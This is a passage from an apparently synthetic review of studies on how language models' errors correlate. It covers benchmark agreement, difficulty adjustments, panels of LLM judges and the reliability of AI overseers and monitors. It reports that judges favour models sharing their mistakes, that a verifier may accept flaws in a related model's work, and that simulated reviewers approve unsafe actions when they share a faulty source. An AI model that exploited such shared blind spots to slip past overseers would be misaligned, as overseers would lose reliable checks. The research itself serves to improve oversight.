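| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Every pair on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. The raw agreement rates overstate the difference between the two leaderboards, because most Hugging Face questions have ten options and HELM's have four. The excess over chance, as a share of its largest possible value, is (0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.40 on HELM and 0.34 on Hugging Face.

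Some pairs of models make almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of HELM's questions. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, or all but about four of some 3,100. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A developer who chose them as overseers because they come from different companies would gain almost nothing from the second one.

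Kim and colleagues regressed each pair's agreement rate on the two models' characteristics to find out what makes models agree. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Characteristic of the pair | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Same base architecture | no data | +7.6 |
| Both one standard deviation above average accuracy | +13.6 | +5.0 |

On HELM, which includes the main commercial models, accuracy matters far more for shared errors than a common developer does. On Hugging Face, where many models are modified versions of the same few base models, a common developer matters more. The published standard errors understate the uncertainty in these effects, because the regression treats the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs as independent data points although they come from only 349 models.

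The effect of accuracy doesn't have to mean that better models share more defects. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some questions are harder than others, and that some wrong answers are closer to the truth and so more tempting to accurate models. Errors in the answer key could have the same effect. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions, and two models both give the true answer to all 30. Each of these matching answers counts as a shared error. If the models are strong and are both marked wrong on only 80 questions in total, the 30 contribute 37.5 percentage points to their agreement rate. If they are weak and are both marked wrong on 400, the 30 contribute only 7.5 points.

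A third dataset uses ratings rather than multiple-choice answers. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own for 450 of the 1,800 combinations. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from the human rating had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because both models' errors are measured against the same human rating, so any quirk in that rating appears in both. If the human's quirks and the two models' own errors are all independent and vary by the same amount, this effect alone produces a correlation of 0.5.

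A simulation using the same ratings shows how correlation affects a set of decisions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none. An applicant whom every firm rejects is like a fault that every overseer misses, but some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% may include correct rejections as well as shared mistakes.

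### Mistakes become more alike as models improve

Goel and colleagues examined the link with accuracy more directly by sorting 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of models from other developers. They used CAPA, a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from two models' accuracies. The models had answered 11,828 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subjects, and questions from 23 reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard.

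Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. It rose in every MMLU-Pro subject and in most of the reasoning tasks, which have at most 250 questions each and so give noisier results. Goel and colleagues also found the rise when they ignored the models' probabilities and when they scored answers only as right or wrong. They did not find it with Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two models' full probability distributions without correcting for accuracy.

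The rise was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow users' requests. Goel and colleagues suggest that many of these models learned from similar instruction data. To test the effect of architecture, they used Falcon3 Mamba, which, unlike most language models, is not a transformer. They compared it with a transformer of the same size from the same developer, and with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar accuracy. The table gives the CAPA values.

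| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that a different architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse, and that training data and fine-tuning may matter more. But architecture may matter more than they suggest. In all four of their comparisons with Llama or Mistral, the Mamba model was less than half as similar to the other model as the Falcon transformer was. They tested only one Mamba model of each type, so the question remains open.

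Kim and colleagues used an agreement rate that covers only questions both models got wrong. Failing on the same hard questions doesn't by itself raise this rate, but questions with one especially tempting wrong option do. Difficulty affects CAPA more, because two models that err independently among equally hard questions will still score as similar if they tend to fail on the same hard ones.

### How an item-response model removes difficulty

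Researchers usually remove difficulty with an item-response model, a tool from educational testing. It estimates how able each test taker is and how hard each question is from the same grid of right and wrong answers. In the version used on benchmark records by Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, the probability that model j answers item i correctly is

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢ·sⱼ + dᵢ)

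Here sⱼ is the model's ability and dᵢ is the item's difficulty, with lower values of dᵢ for harder items. The discrimination, aᵢ, measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, so an item with a discrimination of zero is equally hard for strong and weak models. The cumulative normal distribution function, Φ, converts any number into a probability.

An easy item might have d = 1 and a hard one d = −1, both with a discrimination of 1. A model of ability 0 would answer the easy item correctly 84% of the time and the hard one 16% of the time. A model of ability 1 would answer them correctly 98% and 50% of the time, respectively.

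Once the analyst has found the values that best fit the whole grid, the residual correlation takes three steps.

1. For each model and item, subtract the predicted probability from the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model of ability 0 gets the easy item wrong, its residual is 0 − 0.84 = −0.84. If it gets the hard item wrong, its residual is only −0.16.
2. Subtract each model's average residual, so that a model the fit generally overrates or underrates doesn't distort the result.
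3. Calculate the ordinary correlation between two models' residuals over all the items.

A joint error on the easy item contributes 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.71 to the sum behind the correlation, while a joint error on the hard item contributes 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.03. Errors that are likely under the fitted model add little to this sum. A high residual correlation therefore means that two models often fail together on items they were likely to get right, or succeed together on items they were likely to get wrong.

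Eckhardt and Lee's approach gives each input a single probability of failure. The item-response model refines this by letting the probability also depend on the test taker's ability.

### What happens when difficulty enters the baseline

Jo and colleagues argue that any claim of excess agreement depends on how much agreement the analyst would expect from independent models. They compared four baselines on the same records, covering 72 models from HELM and 451 from Hugging Face. One of them, Nikhil Garg, also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

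1. In the baseline from Kim and colleagues, two models that are both wrong choose among the wrong options at random.
2. In the baseline from Goel and colleagues, two models agree as often as their accuracies predict.
3. An item-response model estimates each model's ability but gives every item the same difficulty.
4. A full item-response model estimates a separate difficulty for each item.

Most pairs of models showed clear excess correlation under the first three baselines, and the excess was slightly higher under the third, the ability-only model, than under the first two. When Jo and colleagues let difficulty vary in the fourth baseline, the excess shrank substantially on both leaderboards, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The comparison between the third and fourth baselines is the most informative because they use the same data and statistic and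 differ only in how they treat difficulty.

Jo and colleagues then let models have up to 64 kinds of ability instead of one. The residual correlations moved towards zero as the number of abilities rose. They prove that this has to happen with any sequence of baselines flexible enough to describe the data arbitrarily well. In the extreme case, the analyst treats each pattern of right and wrong answers across the models as a separate type of item. With ten models there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. Once the analyst knows an item's type, they know which models answered it correctly, so no correlation remains. This generalises the earlier example, in which sorting faults by whether they fell inside a blind spot removed all the correlation.

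A rich enough baseline always produces a residual correlation of zero, so that result is not a discovery in itself. Jo and colleagues advise analysts to decide beforehand what the baseline may explain away, compare several reasonable baselines, and investigate where the results differ.

### A fall from 0.498 to −0.018

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, makes a similar comparison over 27,842 items. The median CAPA between pairs of models was 0.498. Zinner then adjusted the results with a two-parameter item-response model, which also estimates difficulty and discrimination but uses a logistic curve instead of Φ. After this adjustment, the median residual correlation was −0.018. Zinner concludes that most of the shared failure is consistent with shared difficulty, and that high raw agreement alone is not evidence of a hidden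 monoculture.

The two figures differ partly because they are different statistics. CAPA is a chance-corrected rate of agreement, while the residual correlation is an ordinary correlation between deviations from predicted probabilities. Even with no adjustment for difficulty, CAPA and the ordinary phi correlation differed for overseers D and E. To isolate the effect of difficulty, an analyst would have to calculate the same statistic before and after the adjustment, as Jo and colleagues do with their third and fourth baselines.

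The study also has limited coverage. Its 395 models form 77,815 pairs, but only 3,253 (4.2%) had enough items in common to qualify. Readers can't check that selection from the published data.

Zinner also collected new answers from ten endpoints (models as particular providers serve them) on 1,500 fresh items. All ten answered the same questions, which avoids the coverage problem. After the difficulty adjustment, a small positive dependence remained between models from different families (estimate 0.068, interval 0.039 to 0.093). Zinner labels this quantity β. It is not a correlation, so the difference between −0.018 and 0.068 does not mean that dependence rose. The result is still evidence that adjusting for difficulty does not remove all shared failure.

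### A blind spot shared by every model looks like a hard question

A serious objection to all these adjustments is that they can remove the dependence the analyst wants to find. They estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model gets wrong because of a shared gap in their training counts as hard.

The way the model is fitted makes this almost unavoidable. In a logistic item-response model, maximum likelihood sets each item's difficulty so that the predicted number of correct answers equals the actual number. The models' residuals on each item therefore add up to zero, just as deviations from a panel's own mean do. If the residuals of n models have equal variance, their average correlation is again −1/(n − 1), however strongly the models err together. For 72 models this is −0.014, and for ten it is −0.11. The penalties on extreme parameter values that Jo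 and colleagues use weaken this tendency but don't remove it.

A median of −0.018 is thus close to what the method would tend to give whether or not the models shared a large blind spot. The figure for a small selection of pairs could still have come out differently, so it is weak evidence that general dependence is low. The positive estimate from the ten endpoints is more informative, because only those endpoints had answered the fresh items. The items' difficulty was therefore presumably estimated from the same ten endpoints, which would tend to lower the residuals.

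Jo and colleagues' handling of multiple-choice questions illustrates the problem. Their main analysis treats each answer option as a separate item, so HELM's 14,042 questions become 56,168 items. A model gets a wrong option "correct" by not choosing it. If nearly every model chooses the same wrong option, the fit assigns that option a high difficulty, and the shared mistake disappears from the residuals. They got similar results when they treated each question as a single item, but the same objection applies.

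Jo and colleagues demonstrate the problem. They fitted the full model to OpenAI's models alone, which probably have similar architectures and training data, and the residual correlations looked like noise. When they added other developers' models and refitted it, correlation appeared among the OpenAI models, even though those models' answers had not changed. With only one developer's models in the data, the first fit had classified many questions as extremely easy or hard, which the other models' answers contradicted.

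In a second, more controlled experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 57 small models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and should make similar errors, 15 were neural networks and two were logistic regressions. The random forests seemed independent when compared only with one another. Their correlation emerged as the researchers added the neural networks and logistic regressions, and then 25 artificial models with random errors. Jo and colleagues say that monoculture is hard to measure in exactly the cases where it exists.

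If many models or items resemble each other, very different estimates of ability and difficulty fit the data almost equally well, and the residual correlation depends on which estimates the fitting procedure happens to return. More varied models narrow the range of estimates that fit.

The analyst's choice of which models to add can make dependence appear as well as disappear. An artificial model that errs at random, for example, is equally likely to get any question wrong. With enough of these models in the data, the estimated difficulties would tend to even out, and real differences in difficulty would start to count as excess correlation.

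To find the source of the remaining correlation, Jo and colleagues fitted a statistical model with two dimensions of ability. The HELM models lined up along a single dimension that closely tracked accuracy. Jo and colleagues do not take this as evidence of independence, because the HELM models may be too similar to reveal any other pattern. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that were largely unrelated to accuracy or subject but seemed to match their contributors and model families. A two-dimensional baseline would treat the agreement within these clusters as expected, so Jo and colleagues reject it and conclude that some real monoculture exists among the Hugging Face models.

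Zinner, by contrast, found that models that failed together were rarely grouped by developer. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than chance, the match between shared-failure groups and developers was 0.012 for 127 models from six families, and −0.071 in the new panel. These results can be reconciled with the regressions by Kim and colleagues, because a shared developer adds only two to seven points of agreement on average, which may be too little to determine which models cluster together. Zinner warns that the result doesn't make developers irrelevant, and that counting vendors doesn't show how many models are independent.

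### Would human ratings of difficulty help?

An analyst could instead estimate each question's difficulty by asking people how hard it is or measuring how often they get it wrong. Because this estimate wouldn't use the models' answers, a blind spot shared by all the models would no longer automatically count as difficulty.

In the earlier example, every overseer of a certain kind misses the same 39 of 100 faults, and the raw correlation between two overseers is 0.64. Adjusting for difficulty estimated from the overseers themselves can reduce this to zero. If human difficulty ratings are unrelated to which faults the overseers always miss, adjusting for those ratings leaves the correlation at 0.64, and the shared weakness stays visible. If people also find exactly those 39 faults hard and the rest easy, adjusting for their ratings reduces the correlation to zero too.

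Human ratings would therefore reveal blind spots that AI models share with each other but not with people. These are the most useful blind spots to find if a developer has human reviewers, who could catch what the models miss. But human ratings would hide mistakes that models have learned from people, such as common misconceptions.

Human difficulty ratings also have problems. Jo and colleagues point out that any human baseline requires a choice of reference population, and a question in graduate chemistry is hard for most people but not for chemists. Ratings are also imprecise, so adjusting for them would remove too little of the shared trend, as with an imprecise measure of capability. Finally, some questions are hard for language models for reasons other than a gap in knowledge, such as the way a model splits words into tokens. People would rate these questions as easy, so the resulting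 errors would look like a blind spot. Whether that label is wrong depends on the purpose, because a panel of AI overseers misses such errors whatever their cause.

Using human ratings thus replaces an adjustment that tends to remove too much with one that often removes too little. Reporting both would give a better idea of the range than reporting either alone.

### Errors that have a direction

Another weakness of right-or-wrong data is that they look the same whether models miss a question through scattered guesses or a shared misconception. Numerical estimates can distinguish the two because they show whether each model's answer was too high or too low.

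Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions. They measured each error in orders of magnitude, so that an answer ten times too high has an error of +1, and split it into three parts:

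error = the model's overall bias + the model's mean deviation on this question + the rest

Every answer a model gives to a question contains the same first two parts. Only the third varies from one attempt to the next.

The third part was independent. When several copies of a model answered the same question, their deviations from the mean for that question and run had correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. But for the median model, the question-level part accounted for 90.6% of the variance in errors over the whole benchmark. By the formula for the effective number, 30 answers from one such model count as 1.10 independent answers. Thirty answers from different models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.591, would count as 1.65.

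Errors by copies of a model are conditionally independent given the question, but not unconditionally independent, because the copies share a bias on each question. Averaging 30 answers therefore reduced the median model's error by only 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also removed a shared trend. All 15 models overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones. This trend depends on the true size of the answer and needn't be estimated from agreement among the models, so subtracting it can't remove every shared error the way subtracting a fitted difficulty can. It explained only 17% of the median model's question-level variance. Before the adjustment, the average correlation between question-level errors across pairs of different models was 0.83, though a few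 questions with extreme answers inflated this figure. After the adjustment, it was between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on how the researchers treated those questions.

Different models were therefore wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Difficulty that only made models uncertain would not produce this pattern, because their guesses should then be sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič list shared knowledge from similar texts, features of the questions and errors in the answer key as possible causes, and their data are not enough to tell the first two apart. Errors in the answer key are not the main cause, because removing the 5.5% of questions that an audit flagged as possibly mislabelled changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

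Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each model, but it did not beat a team of copies of the best one. None of 4,928 possible mixtures of the 15 models was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. More disagreement doesn't help if the answers still scatter around the same wrong value. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes answers more random, increased disagreement but changed a team's error by about 1% at most.

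The study covers small and medium-sized models, none with extended reasoning. The models estimate quantities, which is a different task from spotting faults. The results show that a large correlation can remain after removing a trend from outside the panel, but they don't measure how large it would be for overseers.

### A level and a trend are separate claims

Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty could explain why models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. They sorted questions by the share of models that answered correctly and calculated the average similarity at each level of difficulty. Similarity was nearly constant, rising slightly for the hardest questions, and they concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder.

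This is compatible with the finding that difficulty accounts for most of the correlation. Jo and colleagues and Zinner address how much models err together, while Goel and colleagues address whether stronger models err together more than weaker ones do.

Varying difficulty can explain most of the joint misses beyond what independence predicts without explaining any of the increase in that excess from weak models to strong ones. Suppose that varying difficulty adds 16 joint misses per 100 faults to what independence predicts, both for a pair of weak models and for a pair of strong ones. Suppose also that similar training data add none for the weak pair and three for the strong pair. Difficulty then accounts for 16 of the strong pair's 19 excess joint misses, but the entire rise from 16 to 19 comes from the training data.

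The reverse can also happen, and the check by Goel and colleagues is less convincing in that case. In the next example, half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the two models in each pair err independently on questions of equal difficulty.

| Pair | Each misses, easy | Each misses, hard | Each misses, overall | Both miss | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 40% | 90% | 65% | 48.5% | 0.27 |
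| Stronger | 10% | 90% | 50% | 41% | 0.64 |

The stronger models have mastered the easy questions but not the hard ones, so their errors concentrate in the hard half of the test. This more than doubles the correlation, although nothing connects the models except the questions. A plot of similarity against difficulty would still be flat, because the correlation is zero within each half. A flat line therefore doesn't rule out difficulty as the cause of the trend. The average also combines models of all capabilities, so it can't show whether similarity still rises with capability among questions of equal difficulty.

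When difficulty is estimated from the models' own answers, residual correlations are better evidence of whether shared error changes with capability than of how much error models share overall. The fit keeps the panel's average residual correlation near zero, but individual pairs can still be above or below it. If strong models shared more errors than weak ones for reasons other than difficulty, pairs of strong models would tend to have higher residual correlations than pairs of weak ones. An analyst could test this by plotting each pair's residual correlation against its accuracy. Zinner's median over all pairs can't show such a trend, because it would be much the same whether residual correlation rose with capability, fell or stayed constant.

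## Controlled tests of AI evaluators

Benchmark records show how models err when they answer questions. Researchers have also tested models as judges, giving every judge the same items and instructions. Some have also varied what the models read, to test whether a shared input makes their errors coincide.

### Nine judges on the same thousand items

Kohli used nine models from seven families as judges, with two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. All came out in 2024 or 2025, so the results apply to an older generation of models. In the main test, the judges read pairs of sentences from a dataset called MNLI and decided whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each judge replied with one word, at temperature 0. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct.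 The 1,000 items were split equally between those with low, moderate and high disagreement among people.

The judges got between 28% and 36% of the items wrong. Over the 36 pairs of judges, the average error correlation was 0.391, and individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The formula for the effective number of overseers then gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

If the correlation fell by half, to 0.20, the panel of nine judges would be equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.20) ≈ 3.5 independent votes.

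*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula describes the noise in a panel's average error only if all the judges' errors are equally variable. That hardly matters here, because error rates of 28% and 36% correspond to variances of 0.20 and 0.23. Kohli also divided nine by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which measures the strongest common pattern in the errors and can reveal a bloc of judges that err together. In the earlier example of five identical judges among nine, this method gives 1.8 effective votes, compared with 2.8 from the formula. For the real panel it gives 2.16, so there is no sign of such a bloc.

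Three other datasets gave similar results. SNLI contains more sentence pairs. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations, and the task in RewardBench is to choose the better of two responses to a request.

| Dataset | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
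| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left the MNLI figure between 2.15 and 2.18. When the judges reasoned step by step, the figure fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that ten open-weight judges provided 3.51 effective votes on RewardBench. This implies an average correlation of about 0.21, less than half of what Kohli found on the same benchmark. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges, which would limit any such panel to between 1.4 and 2.0 effective votes. However, it appears to correlate the judges' scores rather than their errors, so judges who agree because they are both right would be counted as dependent.

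### What the correlation of 0.39 includes

Kohli calculated the raw correlation of 0.391 without removing the effects of item difficulty or label errors, so both also affect the estimate of 2.18 effective votes.

To account for item difficulty, Kohli used a permutation test that shuffled each judge's errors among items with a similar level of human disagreement. This keeps the differences between easy and disputed items but removes any other link between the judges' errors. The average correlation after shuffling was 0.060. Removing this from the original correlation of 0.391 leaves about (0.391 − 0.060)/(1 − 0.060) = 0.35 among items of similar human disagreement, which raises the effective number of judges only to 2.4. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was 2.67.

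Kohli concludes that shared difficulty cannot explain the correlation. This holds for how hard items are for people, measured in broad bands, but the correlation still includes the effect of difficulty that only language models face. The same problem affects the paper's simulation of independent judges, which predicts that the panel would be right on 94% of MNLI items, 22 percentage points more than it was. Difficulty explained 6.8% of this gap with three bands of disagreement and 13.5% with ten. On another dataset, difficulty measured in ten bands explained about a third of the gap.

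Fitting an item-response model to the judges' own answers would create the opposite bias, pushing their average residual correlation towards −1/8. The paper's data therefore don't show how much of the 0.39 comes from shared blind spots and how much from items that are hard for any model.

The errors offer some evidence that the judges share a habit of over-predicting contradiction. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and on 26 of these they called the pair a contradiction, although contradiction was the correct label for only 16.5% of the whole set. If the items were just difficult and left the judges uncertain, their errors would not obviously favour one label so strongly.

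Label errors can also make correct judges appear wrong on the same items. Kohli checked the 28 items, across three datasets, on which the annotators' top two labels were tied. Switching all of these labels changed the effective number by at most 1.3%. But the check doesn't cover items on which most annotators were mistaken or no answer is clearly right. Of the 51 items on which all nine judges were marked wrong, 36 came from the most disputed third and only five from the least disputed third. On 22 of the 51, no label had the support of even half of the annotators.

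As in the benchmark records, faulty labels inflate error correlations most when models are accurate. With two possible labels and an answer key that is wrong on 5% of items, two judges that err independently would show an error correlation of 0.25 if each is truly wrong on 10% of items, but only about 0.03 if each is truly wrong on 30%. Faulty labels are therefore unlikely to explain much of the MNLI result, but they could explain more of the correlation on RewardBench, where the judges were far more accurate.

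Kohli also estimates that ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three human-labelled datasets, roughly twice as many as the AI judges, and suggests that the deficit is specific to language models. The comparison favours people because their own majority defines the correct answer, so a mistake most of them share does not count as an error.

### What a unanimous vote is worth

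All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Kohli estimates that the rate would be about 0.02% if the judges erred independently. A rough calculation also gives a very low rate. Multiplying the nine judges' accuracies predicts that all nine would be right on about 29 items in 1,000, and multiplying their error rates predicts that all nine would be wrong on 0.04 items in 1,000. Even if the judges always chose the same wrong label when they erred, only 0.14% of their unanimous answers would be wrong.

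The 9.1% is closer to what two independent judges would achieve. If each had the panel's average accuracy of 67.5% and split its errors evenly between the two wrong labels, they would be wrong on about 10% of the items they agreed on.

About one in eleven unanimous verdicts on items like these is wrong, and someone deciding whether to trust one doesn't need to know whether the 29 errors come from a blind spot or from hard items. A developer who wants to reduce the errors does need to know, because adding a judge with different training might remove a blind spot, whereas an item that is hard for every available model needs better evidence or a human expert.

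Label errors can make a unanimous vote look less reliable than it is, because a panel that disagrees with a faulty label is right but is counted as wrong. But even if half of the 29 errors were mistakes in the labels, the error rate would still be about 4.5%, more than 200 times what Kohli expects under independence.

Unanimity is still useful as a filter. When the judges disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. A developer who accepted the unanimous verdicts and sent the other 681 items to people would let through 29 errors, or 2.9% of all items, compared with 280 errors if they relied on the panel's majority for every item.

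### Mixed panels and the best single judge

In Kohli's tests, the panel barely beat its best member on MNLI and did worse than its best member on the other three datasets. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors resembled those of several other judges, raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points. Weighting the judges' votes by accuracy, or estimating each judge's typical errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

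A panel with a low effective number of votes can still outperform its best judge. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* amounted to only 2.6 effective votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, a vote among three models corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single models, but it did not clearly beat the best model, which never failed. Whether voting beats the best judge depends on both how much the judges' accuracies differ and how their errors correlate. Developers need an answer key to identify the best judge, and without one, a panel at least keeps them from choosing the worst.

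Evidence is inconsistent on whether mixing model families lowers the correlation between evaluators. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. However, its configurations vary the prompt as well as the model, so some pairs within a family may be a single model with two prompts. In Kohli's MNLI test, the correlation was only 0.05 higher for pairs within a family than for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined two families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel made up of the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, compared with an average of 2.09 for all possible panels of seven. Kohli attributes the lower figure to selection, because the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items.

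*Agreement Overstates Evidence* likewise found that neither model family, prompt style nor training seed accounts for shared errors. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, same-family and cross-family pairs of judges did differ by 0.19, but the ten judges still had only 3.36 effective votes.

### Judges favour models that share their mistakes

A judge's errors can also coincide with those of the model it is grading. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. They used the models' multiple-choice answers to the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge on CAPA. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84.

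In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers as correct when they came from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% when they came from Llama-3.1-70B. However, on the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B answered 41% of questions correctly, compared with 51% for Llama-3.1-70B.

This can happen even if the judge has no preference for a familiar style. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and accepts only answers that match its own. Models S and T each answer 50 questions correctly, including 45 of those 70, so the judge accepts 45 correct answers from each. On the other 30 questions, S gives the same wrong answer as the judge 20 times, and T does so five times. The judge therefore scores S at 65% and T at 50%, although they are equally accurate. A judge is most likely to approve mistakes it would have made itself, and a verifier may likewise accept flaws in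 a related builder's work.

Quality could explain part of the correlation, since capable judges tend to resemble capable models, which deserve higher scores. When Goel and colleagues held each graded model's accuracy constant, the correlation between score and similarity fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. Similarity tended to matter more for small judges. Accuracy was measured on the multiple-choice version, so it is an imperfect measure of the quality of the free-text answers, and some of the remaining correlation may reflect quality.

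*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses a stricter control by comparing how different judges rank the same anonymous medical answers. Judges from a model's own family ranked its answers 1.27 positions closer to first place than other judges did, and answer quality cannot explain the difference because the answers were identical. However, the family figure includes judges that ranked their own answers, where the effect was a similar 1.22 positions. The effect of family alone would be clearer if no judge scored its own answers, a restriction that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) adopts.

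*Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for answer quality and found that GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore remove some of this bias, but that judge could still favour models outside its family that make the same mistakes it does.

### Eight models and one faulty input

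Evaluators may also fail together because they read the same faulty material. Zinner (2026), in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, tested this by giving corrupted tasks to eight routes, each a specific model served by a specific provider. The tasks covered arithmetic, constraints, extracting information and calling software tools, and each task had a pool of possible corruptions. In one condition all eight routes received the same corruption, and in the other each route received its own, drawn at random from the pool. To succeed, a route had to flag the error, locate it, supply the correct replacement in a set format and answer the task.

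The results for 1,677 tasks were as follows.

| Outcome | Separate draws | Same corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate of a route | 59.23% | 59.91% |
| At least four of eight routes fail | 69.65% | 68.99% |
| All eight routes fail | 4.59% (77 tasks) | 6.98% (117 tasks) |

The average barely changed, and the interval for its change (−0.12 to +1.45 percentage points) includes zero. The share of cases in which all eight failed together rose by about half, with an interval of 0.95 to 3.82 percentage points for the increase.

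Average accuracy does not show this effect because it depends only on how often each route fails, not on whether the routes fail on the same tasks. Suppose a pool holds four corruptions, and one defeats every route while the others defeat none. Each route then fails a quarter of the time in both conditions. If the routes share a corruption, all eight fail together on a quarter of the tasks, but if each draws separately, they all fail only when every route draws the bad one, which has a probability of (1/4)⁸, or about one in 65,000. In the experiment, both conditions used the same pool, so the average should have stayed nearly constant by design. A developer who monitored only average accuracy would not have noticed the 40 extra tasks on which no route succeeded.

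The real effect was much smaller than in this example because no single corruption defeats every route as completely, and the routes already failed together on hard tasks. If the eight routes had failed independently at a rate of 59.23%, all eight would have failed together on at most about 25 tasks, but under separate draws they did so on 77. By Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning, varying task difficulty would be enough to produce such an excess, and sharing a corruption adds to it only where that corruption is hard for several routes.

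The study missed its own criteria for confirmation, and nobody has peer-reviewed it. Zinner weighted all tasks equally, although the protocol called for fixed equal weights for groups of tasks. Zinner also collected the data without first doing a required check that there would be enough usable data. In hindsight, the study would have failed that check. The comparisons in the table came after the planned analysis and are not corrected for how many were made.

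The planned analysis compared how unevenly failures were spread across tasks in the two conditions. It divided the variance of the panel's failure share by the variance expected if the routes' errors were uncorrelated. When routes have equal failure rates, this ratio equals 1 + (n − 1)ρ, the denominator in the formula for the effective number of routes. The ratio was 1.129 times as large when the corruption was shared (interval 1.060 to 1.203), which corresponds to a drop of about 11% in the effective number.

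That result concerns full repairs in the required format. For failure to notice the corruption at all, which is closer to a miss by an overseer, the ratio was 1.038 (interval 0.948 to 1.137). The experiment is therefore some evidence that shared input concentrates failures, but it doesn't establish that evaluators overlook the same corruption more often.

Zinner's earlier study suggests that the effect on joint failure depends on the type of fault. Shared wrong evidence modestly increased joint failure in an older panel, where the data were limited, and produced no clear change in a newer panel tested on only 100 items. A severe conflict between instructions multiplied joint failures by 4.3 (interval 3.4 to 5.9).

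### A simulation of shared evidence

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* makes a stronger case for separating evidence, but its figures come from a simulation without language models. Three simulated reviewers decide whether to approve an unsafe action, such as deleting a database that is still in use, and two approvals are enough for it to pass. A fault corrupts one source of evidence, and the simulation varies whether all three reviewers rely on that source and whether they carry the same model label.

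| Reviewers | Unsafe approvals, shared faulty source | Unsafe approvals, separate sources |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97.3% | 6.7% |
| Different models | 96.8% | 6.7% |

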